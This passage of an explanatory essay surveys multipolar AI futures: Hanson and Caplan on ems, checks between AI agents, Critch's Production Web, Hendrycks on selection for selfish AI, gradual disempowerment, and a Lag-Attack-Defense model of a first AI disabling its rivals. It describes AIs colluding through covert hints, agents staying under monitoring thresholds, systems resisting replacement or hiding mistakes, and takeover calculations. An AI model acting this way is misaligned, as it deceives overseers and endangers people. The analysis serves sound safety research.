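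Small risks also accumulate. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that ems would experience millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope and few guarantees. Caplan's calculation assumes that every generation poses the same risk. A law that had survived fifty generations might be more secure than a new one, but Hanson's argument does not show that it would be.

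### Building checks into the system

In Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of their book *Gaming the Future*, Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann propose building on arrangements that already limit power. They describe civilisation as a superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of many people and institutions, and they would add AI systems to it instead of creating one AI to rule it. Their main model is the US Constitution, which limited each official's powers and set institutions against one another. It made government slower in order to reduce the danger of tyranny.

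They argue that this can work if every participant is small compared with the rest. Each then has more to gain from the others' voluntary cooperation than from trying to seize what they have. If one participant becomes nearly as large as everyone else combined, that incentive may disappear.

They also think that trying to build a singleton is dangerous even if the attempt fails. A government that expects a rival to gain permanent control through AI has a reason to attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, even if such an AI is impossible to build.

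Checks between AI systems can fail if the systems collude. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal this but allowed it to discuss the weather. When asked whether to invest, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood the warning.

Tomašev and colleagues propose detailed rules for markets in which AI agents buy and sell services. Each agent would have a reputation based on its past conduct and an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Agents that broke trust would lose access to the market. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The bond has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. If an agent gains 10 units by cheating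 and keeps them even when caught, and the overseer catches one cheat in four, the bond must exceed 40 units to make cheating unprofitable on average.

The researchers also propose circuit breakers like those stock exchanges use to halt trading during a crash. Monitoring software would look for warning signs, such as a jump in transactions or one group hoarding computing power. It could first raise fees or slow down particular agents, and in a serious case pause all non-essential activity until investigators had found the cause. Agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold, so some triggers would be secret and change over time.

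Other rules deal with harm that agents do to one another. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a higher fee than one that added something new. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could drive out careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more, but acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

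The proposal would also limit how much power and computing any agent or group could accumulate. Whoever captured the system that enforces this limit could disable it or use it as a weapon. An authority that could shut down any agent, and that no group of agents could resist, would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The proposal therefore needs several independent overseers that can also restrain one another.

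### Training in isolation

Rules may not be enough if developers train AI systems as though other agents will not react to what those systems do. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that most current methods do this. Developers train a model on fixed data, adjust it using a fixed measure of good behaviour and test it on fixed problems. The researchers call this approach solipsistic because it treats other agents as part of a fixed environment.

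The standard mathematical model of a decision-maker has the same limitation. It assumes that an action *a* in situation *s* leads to a new situation *s′* with a probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that does not depend on the decision-maker's overall strategy. That assumption fails once other agents observe the strategy and adapt to it. The harder a system exploits a pattern in the old data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears.

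They illustrate this with an imagined evening in San Francisco. Three AI booking systems reserve tables that their users may not need, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Although each system does what its designers asked, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner.

Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This process can include competition. A system might keep every promise it makes and still be uncooperative in this sense.

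Critics could object that one well-designed system would be easier to make safe than many interacting ones. Trivedi and colleagues answer that even a single system has to deal with people, institutions and other software, and that nothing would compensate for its flaws. Critics could also object that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. Trivedi and colleagues respond that this requires identifiable partners who deal with each other repeatedly, as well as reputations and punishment. AI systems often deal with one another anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies. This supports the case for identities and bonds in agent markets.

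Developers can already train models to behave cooperatively, but the researchers doubt that this will last once other agents start looking for weaknesses in the trained behaviour. They also doubt that existing laws will be enough, because a capable system may find loopholes faster than regulators can close them.

The hardest objection for people who hold this view is that a sufficiently capable system could predict how everyone would react. They point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders respond to the forecasts. This is good evidence about contests between traders of similar ability. It is weaker evidence about a system far more capable than everyone else, which might be able to disable its rivals without predicting their behaviour in detail. The argument is therefore strongest in a world that already has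 many comparable systems.

### Learning from mistakes

Supporters of this view also claim that having many systems would give people more chances to correct their mistakes. If the first powerful AI takes permanent control, its designers have to get its goals right the first time, but if it remains one system among many, they can study what went wrong and build the next one differently. Researchers developed today's safety methods through this kind of trial and error on earlier language models. In 2015, they would have struggled to design these methods without having seen such models.

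How much this helps depends on how many flawed systems it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose each of thirty equally strong systems has an independent 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is 96%, while the chance that a majority are flawed is less than one in 100 million. Thirty systems are therefore far safer than one if the sound systems can contain the flawed ones, but much more dangerous if a single flawed system can do irreparable damage.

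The flaws may not be independent, because developers often use similar data and training methods. In the extreme case, a flaw in one system would be present in all thirty, and there would be a 10% chance that none of them could be relied on to contain the others. Later systems would also inherit the flaw unless someone noticed it and changed the method.

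## The view that many systems would persist and competition would harm everyone

Other writers also expect many AI systems to coexist, but they think competition would gradually destroy most of what people value. A system that uses resources for human welfare has less for growth and defence, so it falls behind systems that don't. As in the public goods game, every system could dislike the result and still be unable to prevent it alone.

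### What competition removes

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom warned that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating every kind of being that people care about. In one scenario, people upload their minds to computers and then replace one mental faculty after another with specialised software that does the job better. Eventually the economy is full of intelligent processes, but nobody in it is conscious. In the other scenario, the survivors are conscious but only work. Bostrom suggested that humour, music and dancing may have spread because they helped our ancestors attract mates and allies. They could disappear if they no longer gave a competitive advantage.

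The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the general pattern in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until the island can't feed any more rats. One group then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of its members starve. After some generations, no rat makes art, yet the rats are as crowded and hungry as before. Alexander sees the same process in business, where a clothing manufacturer who wants to pay higher wages can't if rivals with lower prices would then take his customers.

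Alexander thinks four things have kept this process in check so far:

- **Spare resources:** When there is more than enough for everyone, wasteful competitors survive too. Alexander compares the present to the brief period of plenty after a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor.
- **Physical limits:** Even a ruthless employer has to let workers eat and sleep, and no group of people can double its numbers in a month.
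- **Dependence on people:** A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to offer wages that attract Ethiopian workers and coffee that American customers will buy.
- **Coordination:** Governments, guilds and social norms can punish anyone who gains an advantage by harming the rest.

Advanced AI could weaken the first three. AI systems can copy themselves until they use up any spare computing power, and they don't need sleep. If robots pick the coffee, the plantation no longer needs to keep its workers happy, and those workers may have no money to spend as customers. Preventing harmful competition would then depend almost entirely on coordination.

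Bostrom and Alexander both conclude that a singleton with good values might be the only lasting solution. Some people who expect one system to take control share this hope, but Bostrom and Alexander don't think one necessarily will. Alexander compares such a ruler to an absolute monarch, who doesn't have to compete with anyone. Some readers objected that real monarchs compete constantly, because they need the support of generals and officials who could replace them. Hanson's em rulers, who fill trusted posts with their own copies, might avoid this problem, but a treaty organisation run by many AI systems would not.

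### A 5% handicap over a century

Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in size over time. Suppose two types of AI system, A and B, start with equal resources. Type A reinvests everything and doubles in size every year. Type B spends some of its resources on human welfare and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. B's size relative to A's then falls by 5% each year.

| Years | B's size relative to A's | B's share of the total |
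|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% |
| 50 | 8% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Type B also grows during this time, reaching about 87 trillion times its original size after fifty years, so its spending on welfare grows enormously too. B's falling share harms people only when resources run short, because B can then grow only if others get less, and A can outbid or overpower it.

No economy could double every year for a century without running out of materials and energy. If growth stopped after ten years, B would still have 37% of everything. The result therefore depends on how long growth lasts as well as on the size of the handicap.

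The outcome also depends on whether B's spending rises with its wealth. Suppose B doubles every year like A but pays a fixed sum each year to support a human population of constant size. If that sum is 5% of B's initial resources, B levels off at about 95% of A's size, because the payment soon becomes trivial. If the sum is 90%, B levels off at 10% of A's size, and if it is more than 100%, B goes bankrupt. Supporting people could therefore eliminate an AI system early on, even though it would cost a mature AI economy very little.

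### Patience and secure property

Paul Christiano, who doubted that AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage without a very fast change, also disputes the claim that selection favours selfishness. He argues that selection favours patient agents that acquire resources, whatever they want the resources for. An altruist that wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to expand as an agent that wants to fill it with copies of itself, and it can invest now and give later.

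In the example, a patient altruist would behave exactly like type A for a hundred years and end with half of all resources. That is about 150 times what type B would have, even counting everything B had spent on welfare. Similarly, patient investors eventually own most of the wealth.

History does not look like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so they needed direct drives to eat, fight and reproduce. People can't reliably pass on their values either. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation gradually takes on the values of the people it hires. AI systems might be able to plan over centuries and build successors that share their goals exactly. If so, evolution would no longer favour a drive to expand over a reasoned decision to expand.

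Patience doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though, because it helps fanatics as much as altruists. Christiano's optimism also depends on his view that people's long-term values are fairly similar and mostly decent. Giving later may also do nothing for people alive now. If they die before the altruist starts to spend, the altruist will have to create new people or help someone else.

The main dispute is whether the altruist can keep what it saves. Christiano's argument is strongest if property is secure. Competition may be intense, but it ends once every star or power station has an owner whose claim the others respect. A system can then stop reinvesting and spend its income on welfare without losing what it owns.

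If property is insecure, the competition never ends. A rival can attack the altruist as soon as it diverts resources from defence to welfare, so giving is never safe. Other systems could also persuade or reprogram the altruist's successors. As in Caplan's calculation about ems, even a small risk of losing everything adds up over time.

In a world of comparable systems, property would be secure only if defence took fewer resources than attack or if most systems upheld laws protecting it. People who expect competition to be harmful usually doubt that such protection would last. Christiano acknowledges the danger of war and of a scramble for unclaimed resources in space, but he sees these as reasons to negotiate treaties. He doesn't think they show that selection must eliminate human values.

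### The Production Web

The best-known story about harmful competition among AI systems comes from AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins with software that helps managers by analysing a company's finances, work and internal relations. Managers find that it can run most of their departments directly. Companies that use it make decisions faster and other companies begin to fall behind, so the software spreads to almost every industry.

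The most automated companies then start trading with one another. Mining, property, construction and electricity companies supply robot-run factories that can make almost anything, and one company writes software that improves the management software. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can operate without buying anything from the rest of the economy. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of these companies' workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

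Each company seems to be trying to maximise production, but its actual goals are hidden in a large neural network that its developers trained to produce good business results. At first this looks like a great success, because goods become very cheap. But banks are too slow for the new companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the payment records that would have shown them what was going on. Courts can't easily find harm either, because competition law in the story is mainly about whether consumers are better off.

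Even the companies' directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer need human approval, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

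Critch varies the story to show that the ending does not depend on who does what. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies spend money. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and grow rapidly, while stricter countries must follow or lose influence. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments can't without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

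He calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It tends to continue even if someone interferes with one participant, and different participants can fill the same role. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave it. If the same is true of automated companies, fixing or closing one would achieve little, because a competitor would take over its role.

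A faster version takes about two years. Automated trading organisations appear on the internet, strike deals with nearly every large company within 150 days and win public support by building free houses, at first 10,000 a day. Three of them later begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide the planet into three sectors to avoid a conflict. This agreement does not protect people, who run out of the same essential resources.

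This version is a weaker fit than the others for Critch's claim that no one is at fault. The organisations plant news stories to improve their own reputation, and armed drones visit political leaders to encourage them to give up nuclear weapons. A system that does this is dangerous whether or not it has competitors. The slower versions better support the idea that ordinary commercial decisions could add up to a disaster.

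### Would loyal systems let this happen?

In the discussion that followed, Christiano made a similar objection to all the stories. If a company's AI worked for its shareholders, it could compete as hard as the others and still give them the proceeds. Competition explains why companies would produce and invest as much as possible, but not why their owners would end up with nothing. A loyal system would warn the directors long before food and oxygen became scarce, and when they did, it would work to secure them for its owners.

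He concluded that the systems in the stories were misaligned, meaning they did not pursue what the people they worked for wanted. They knew they could have done something much better for those people but did not. On this view, the disaster would come from a failure to align individual systems, and competition would matter mainly because it pushed companies to use unreliable ones.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It may warn the directors that its decisions will drift from what they want, but they tell it to go ahead because their competitors are doing the same. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but the boards fail to agree, and competition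 law may prohibit an agreement.

He illustrated the danger with a system that is 99.99% aligned and whose imperfections multiply with each decision. After 10,000 decisions the figure falls to about 37%, and after a million it is close to zero. If the board corrects the system after every hundred decisions, it never falls below 99%. This is why giving up the meetings could matter so much, but the calculation applies only if each error builds on the last. A system that noticed and corrected its own errors would not drift in this way.

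Christiano was not persuaded. He thought a system that kept the board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the board really wanted was a typical example of misalignment. Critch called a system aligned if it followed its instructions fairly well, including an instruction to hurry. They therefore disagreed partly about what counts as misalignment, but they also drew different practical conclusions. Christiano wanted more research on making each system do what its user wants. Critch thought companies already had strong reasons to pay for this research, and that an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could reach agreements.

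Another participant in the discussion doubted that competing boards could cause such a disaster if governments had honest AI advisers. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in annual output, and China produced more than $14 trillion, so he argued that a handful of governments could force their companies to slow down. Those governments would have every reason to do so if their advisers told them that they were about to die. He conceded that governments might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that small firms or countries might one day match the great powers. His argument is therefore less reassuring if tens of comparable systems would all have to accept the slowdown.

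In 2021 Critch put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at around 3% at most. These were personal judgements, and both were lower than his estimates three years earlier.

Christiano's objection is convincing if systems are loyal enough to tell their owners about a danger and to return control when asked. It is weaker if owners can't act on the warning without losing their business to a competitor. They would then have the same problem as the contributors in the public goods game, and better information would not solve it unless they could also make an enforceable agreement.

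### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, thinks natural selection will shape AI systems even if nobody designs them to compete. It requires variation, inheritance and differences in how well each variant spreads. AI development has all three, because developers produce many versions of a system, base new versions on the successful ones and abandon the rest.

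Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. He uses "selfish" as biologists do, for behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it involves bad intentions. An agent that resists replacement or hides its mistakes could outlast one that doesn't, if its users don't notice. Making a few systems safe would not be enough, because while some developers might build altruistic systems, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

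Evolution also produced altruism in humans, but Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind it may not protect people from AI. Relatives help one another because they share genes, but AI systems would have more in common with one another than with humans. People also return favours, but doing so is worthwhile only while each side has something useful to offer. A system that could do everything better by itself would gain little from human help.

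A possible objection is that people choose which AI systems survive, much as breeders choose dogs. Dogs became friendlier because people kept the friendly ones, and customers prefer helpful software to harmful software. This pressure should continue as long as people do the choosing and can judge the results, but it selects for what customers can see. In Alexander's coffee example, a plantation that secretly uses a toxic pesticide can sell cheaper coffee and drive out honest growers. An AI that merely seems helpful could spread for the same reason, and human choice would have even less effect if AI systems did most of the buying.

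Selection acts much more strongly when traits are inherited reliably. A religious sect whose members have ten children per couple would grow fivefold each generation if all the children stayed. If 80% leave and have ordinary families, the sect doesn't grow at all. Copies of a program are exact, so software doesn't lose traits this way, and even a slight advantage can accumulate. Hendrycks's argument and Christiano's both depend on exact copying. It would preserve selfish behaviour where that helps a system spread, but it would also let an altruistic system keep its values for as long as it could compete.

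### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, the AI researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues extended this kind of argument beyond companies. They used the term "gradual disempowerment" for people losing influence over society step by step as AI replaces them. This can happen without a sudden seizure of power or hostile AI systems.

They start by observing that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to run them. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but people also have power because they are useful. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep many of them willing to cooperate. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the fighting, the government can ignore its citizens more easily. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend less on their people's consent.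 Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found the oil.

Losses in one area could also make losses in another harder to reverse. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could make those laws seem reasonable. People might normally respond to job losses by voting for new protections, but this would be less effective if they were also losing political influence.

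Christiano's objection is weaker here than against the Production Web. An AI that faithfully served a government could help it ignore its citizens, and one that faithfully served a company could help it lobby for weaker laws. Every system could do what its owner wanted while most people, who owned none of the important systems, lost influence. People with their own AI advisers would at least understand what was happening and might organise against it early, while governments and employers still needed them.

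The process would also take time, giving people more opportunities to respond than a sudden takeover would. But noticing the problem is not enough to solve it, because a person who refuses to use AI may earn less and a country that refuses may fall behind its neighbours. Critch recommends both AI systems that strongly prefer to keep humans alive and in control and rules that reduce the pressure to produce regardless of the harm. He does not regard every self-sustaining process as harmful, and he supports a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding better ways to control AI.

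Hanson argues that suppressing competition too thoroughly is dangerous because organisations decay over time, and competition at the largest scale has so far been the only reliable way to replace the decayed ones. A world authority strong enough to stop AI systems from sacrificing human welfare would face no outside competitor, so its mistakes could last. This is a reason to limit what such an authority controls. It could, for example, protect people's food, land and air while leaving AI companies free to compete in other ways, as long as it remained strong enough to enforce these protections on the fastest-growing systems.

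## Could the first system disable its rivals before they can defend themselves?

All three views depend on whether the first very capable AI system could disable the others before they could defend themselves. If it could, a world of many comparable systems might never come about. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the philosophers who named the polarity problem, treat this as a race between one system's attack and another's defence.

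### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Their model supposes that the first system wants to stop any rival from interfering with its plans, so it attacks as soon as it can. The second system expects this and builds a defence as soon as it can. Four lengths of time describe the race:

- **Takeoff time (*T*)** runs from a system's creation until it acts on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
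- **Lag time (*L*)** is how long after the first system's takeoff the second one's begins.
- **Attack time (*A*)** is how long the first system then needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- **Defence time (*D*)** is how long the second system needs, after its own takeoff, to make itself safe from such an attack.

Counting from the start of its takeoff, the first system can strike at *T* + *A*. The second system starts *L* later, so its defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The first system prevails if

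*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*.

Subtracting *T* from both sides leaves

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The first system wins if its attack time is less than the lag time plus the defence time. Takeoff time cancels out because it delays both systems equally. If takeoff lasts two years instead of two days, both the attack and the defence come almost two years later.

This rule favours the attacker. If the first system's lead is longer than the time it needs to attack, it wins even against a rival that could defend itself instantly. If defending takes longer than attacking, the first system wins even without a lead.

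Bostrom, by contrast, thinks the shape of the takeoff matters. In one of his examples, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to crossover, but only three more to reach superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start becomes superintelligent three months before the second project reaches crossover. The shape of the takeoff makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, because an attack's success depends only on whether it comes in time, however capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape would matter if greater capability made an attack more likely to succeed.

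A difference in the length of the two takeoffs would also matter. Suppose the lag is 15 days, but the leader's takeoff lasts 40 days longer because its developers do safety work that the second system's developers skip. The second system then finishes 25 days before the first and becomes the more likely attacker.

### Two numerical cases

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a normal distribution (a bell curve). The table shows the mean times in their two cases, which could be measured in days.

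| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Average delay of defence behind attack | Probability that the first system prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 | Nearly 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | −12 | About 0.003 |

In the first case, the standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1 days, so the delay has a standard deviation of √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3 days. The mean delay of 57 days is so much larger than this that chance almost never reverses the result. In the second case, the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1 days, which combine to about 4.4 days. The defence is ready 12 days early on average, so the first system wins only if chance shifts the timing in its favour by at least about 2.8 of these combined standard deviations.

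Both results look more certain than they should because the assumed standard deviations are small. If the standard deviation of attack time in the second case were 10 days instead of 3, the first system's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 13%. Someone who doesn't know whether an attack would take a week or a year should not be confident in either result.

A rougher method requires only a judgement about which times are longer. Lag, attack and defence times can be ranked by length in six ways, and the first system is certain to prevail in the four where attack time is not the longest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months while attack and defence take days. This person might give those four rankings a combined probability of 0.92. The first system's chance of prevailing could be higher than that, because it may also prevail in the other two rankings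 if lag and defence together take longer than the attack.

### Why a system might choose not to attack

The first system might not attack even if it would probably win. Suppose it values victory at 100, coexistence with its rival at 60, and a failed attack at 0. If its chance of winning is *p*, attacking is worth 100*p* on average, so it attacks only if *p* is above 0.6. It would therefore attack with a 0.92 chance of winning, but not if coexistence were worth 95, perhaps because trade was very profitable.

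The consequences of a failed attack matter as much as the chance of success. If failure left the system no worse off than peace, any chance of success would make an attack worthwhile. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failure worse for the attacker. Other systems could retaliate or refuse to trade with it. Developers could also give systems goals that limit how much they gain from extra power.

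The second system has an easier decision than the first. It loses everything if it is attacked while undefended, so it has a reason to build defences even if they will probably come too late. It could attack instead, but this works only if its lag behind the first system, plus the time it needs to attack, is shorter than the time the first system needs to build defences. The first system might also strike while the second is preparing its attack.

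Attacks become less attractive if neither system knows which is ahead. Suppose two systems know that one is 180 days ahead of the other, but not which one. An attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. If the leader starts on day 0, its attack would succeed, because it would be ready on day 30 and the other system's defence wouldn't be ready until day 190. The other system's attack would fail, because it wouldn't be ready until day 210 and the leader could have a defence by day 10. A system that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind therefore has a 50% chance of success, which is below the 60% it would need in the earlier example. It also has more reason to defend itself, since it may be the one behind.

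This suggests that secrecy about progress could prevent an attack. Political scientists often recommend openness instead, because rivals that know each other's strength find it easier to agree on terms. The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that the systems won't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that concessions would make the leader stronger, and that it would still gain from attacking after receiving them. If the systems could enforce an agreement, openness might be safer than secrecy.

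### Beating twenty-nine rivals

With more than two systems, the first must beat every rival to gain sole control. It has to divide its resources among several attacks, which probably makes each one slower. The lag between one system's takeoff and the next also shrinks as more developers compete. If thirty systems began takeoff at regular intervals over a year, a new one would start about every 12 days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a single victor becomes less likely as the number of systems grows.

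The first system's chance of disabling all its rivals depends partly on whether its attacks succeed or fail together. Suppose it has a 0.92 chance of disabling each of 29 rivals. If the results are independent, its chance of disabling them all is 0.92²⁹, or about 0.09. But if it uses one method that works on either all of them or none, its chance is still 0.92.

| Chance against each rival | Chance against all 29, if independent | Chance against all 29, if one method works on all or none |
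|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

Even if each attack succeeds or fails independently, having many rivals gives little protection against a very reliable attacker. Real systems would probably fall between the two extremes, because thirty developers might use the same chips, operating systems or electricity grid. If there were an even chance that all 29 rivals shared such a weakness, the leader's chance of success in the first row would be about one half.

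Differences between systems can therefore protect them more than numbers alone, but people would find it harder to make thirty different systems safe with one method. Several rivals could also form a coalition against the leader, but only if enough of them survived its first attack.

### How quickly capability would have to double

The model treats attack time as fixed, but a system far more capable than its rivals would probably need less time. A lead of a few weeks could then be decisive if capability doubled many times during the lead. If the lead lasts *L* weeks and capability doubles every *d* weeks, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the second system. The table shows this ratio for a lead of 13 weeks.

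| Doubling time | Doublings during the lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 13 weeks | 1 | 2-fold |
| 4 weeks | 3.25 | 9.5-fold |
| 1 week | 13 | About 8,000-fold |

A leader with a 1.4-fold advantage would still have to take its rivals seriously, while one with an 8,000-fold advantage might not. However, capability has no natural unit, and nobody knows how much capability a successful attack would require.

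METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length was doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models in early 2026. At that rate, a system with a 13-week lead could complete tasks 1.8 times as long as its rivals could. This gives some idea of the current pace, though being able to do longer tasks is not the same as being able to win a conflict.

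If both systems keep doubling at the same steady rate, the second stays 13 weeks behind and the leader's advantage doesn't change. The advantage grows only if progress accelerates. If progress slows because each improvement is harder to find than the last, the second system catches up.

To double every week, a system would have to improve without training a new large model each time, for example by rewriting the software around it or by learning as it worked. Outside estimates noted in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggest that the largest training runs take three to four months, so a 13-week lead leaves time for about one.

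A leader might also try to extend its lead by keeping its inventions secret while learning from everyone else's. This is expensive, since a company that sells nothing has less money to spend on computers. Investors or a government could cover the cost for a few years, which might be long enough if progress were fast. A state is better placed to try this than a small company, which could not easily outspend the rest of the world for long.

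### Leads and self-improvement in late 2026

A company that pulls ahead in AI can lose its lead, at least at the recent pace of progress. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), compares companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the general ability of AI models. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI pulled ahead. Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar amount in late 2025, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

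These comparisons may miss part of the gap. A commentator quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they release. The lag that matters is between companies' best internal systems, and outsiders can't measure it well.

The most direct evidence about self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its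 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR also found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

If METR is right, AI must have increased researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

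1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of the work. Making it two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work.
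3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining it takes more work still. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now makes researchers about ten times as fast.

Cotra thinks this process could accelerate itself, because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. A simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that better AI has added much more research labour than he expected. But he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later, and that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

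nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic each accelerated once, by about a factor of two, and neither then accelerated again. OpenAI's acceleration came before AI agents were good enough to do much research. Anthropic may simply have adopted a similar training method a year later. The redacted evidence might rule this out, but the published index can't.

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show a sharper change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's results for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

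gw argues that this may have little to do with self-improvement. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary research and unused computing power may have paid off at the same time. The earlier data fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training.

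Loss is therefore an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no similar break. METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

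Under the doubling condition, these accelerations could increase the advantage from a given lead. Suppose capability used to double every 26 weeks, so that a 13-week lead gave a 1.4-fold advantage. The same lead would give a 2-fold advantage if progress became twice as fast, and about an 11-fold advantage if the sevenfold acceleration in loss meant a sevenfold acceleration in capability. For an 8,000-fold advantage, progress would have to become 26 times as fast. None of the measurements show anything close to that, though progress that speeds up further progress could eventually reach that rate.

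### Whether attackers or defenders benefit more

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect computer attacks to be one of the main ways AI systems would fight. They cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it as investment grows. A defender has to find nearly every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

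Suppose a rival's software has 100 flaws, and each side independently has the same chance of finding any particular flaw.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender misses |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

In this example, better tools help the attacker until both sides can find half the flaws. Defenders become reasonably safe only when they can find almost all of them. A period of rapid improvement could therefore be especially dangerous, even if the most advanced systems eventually become hard to attack.

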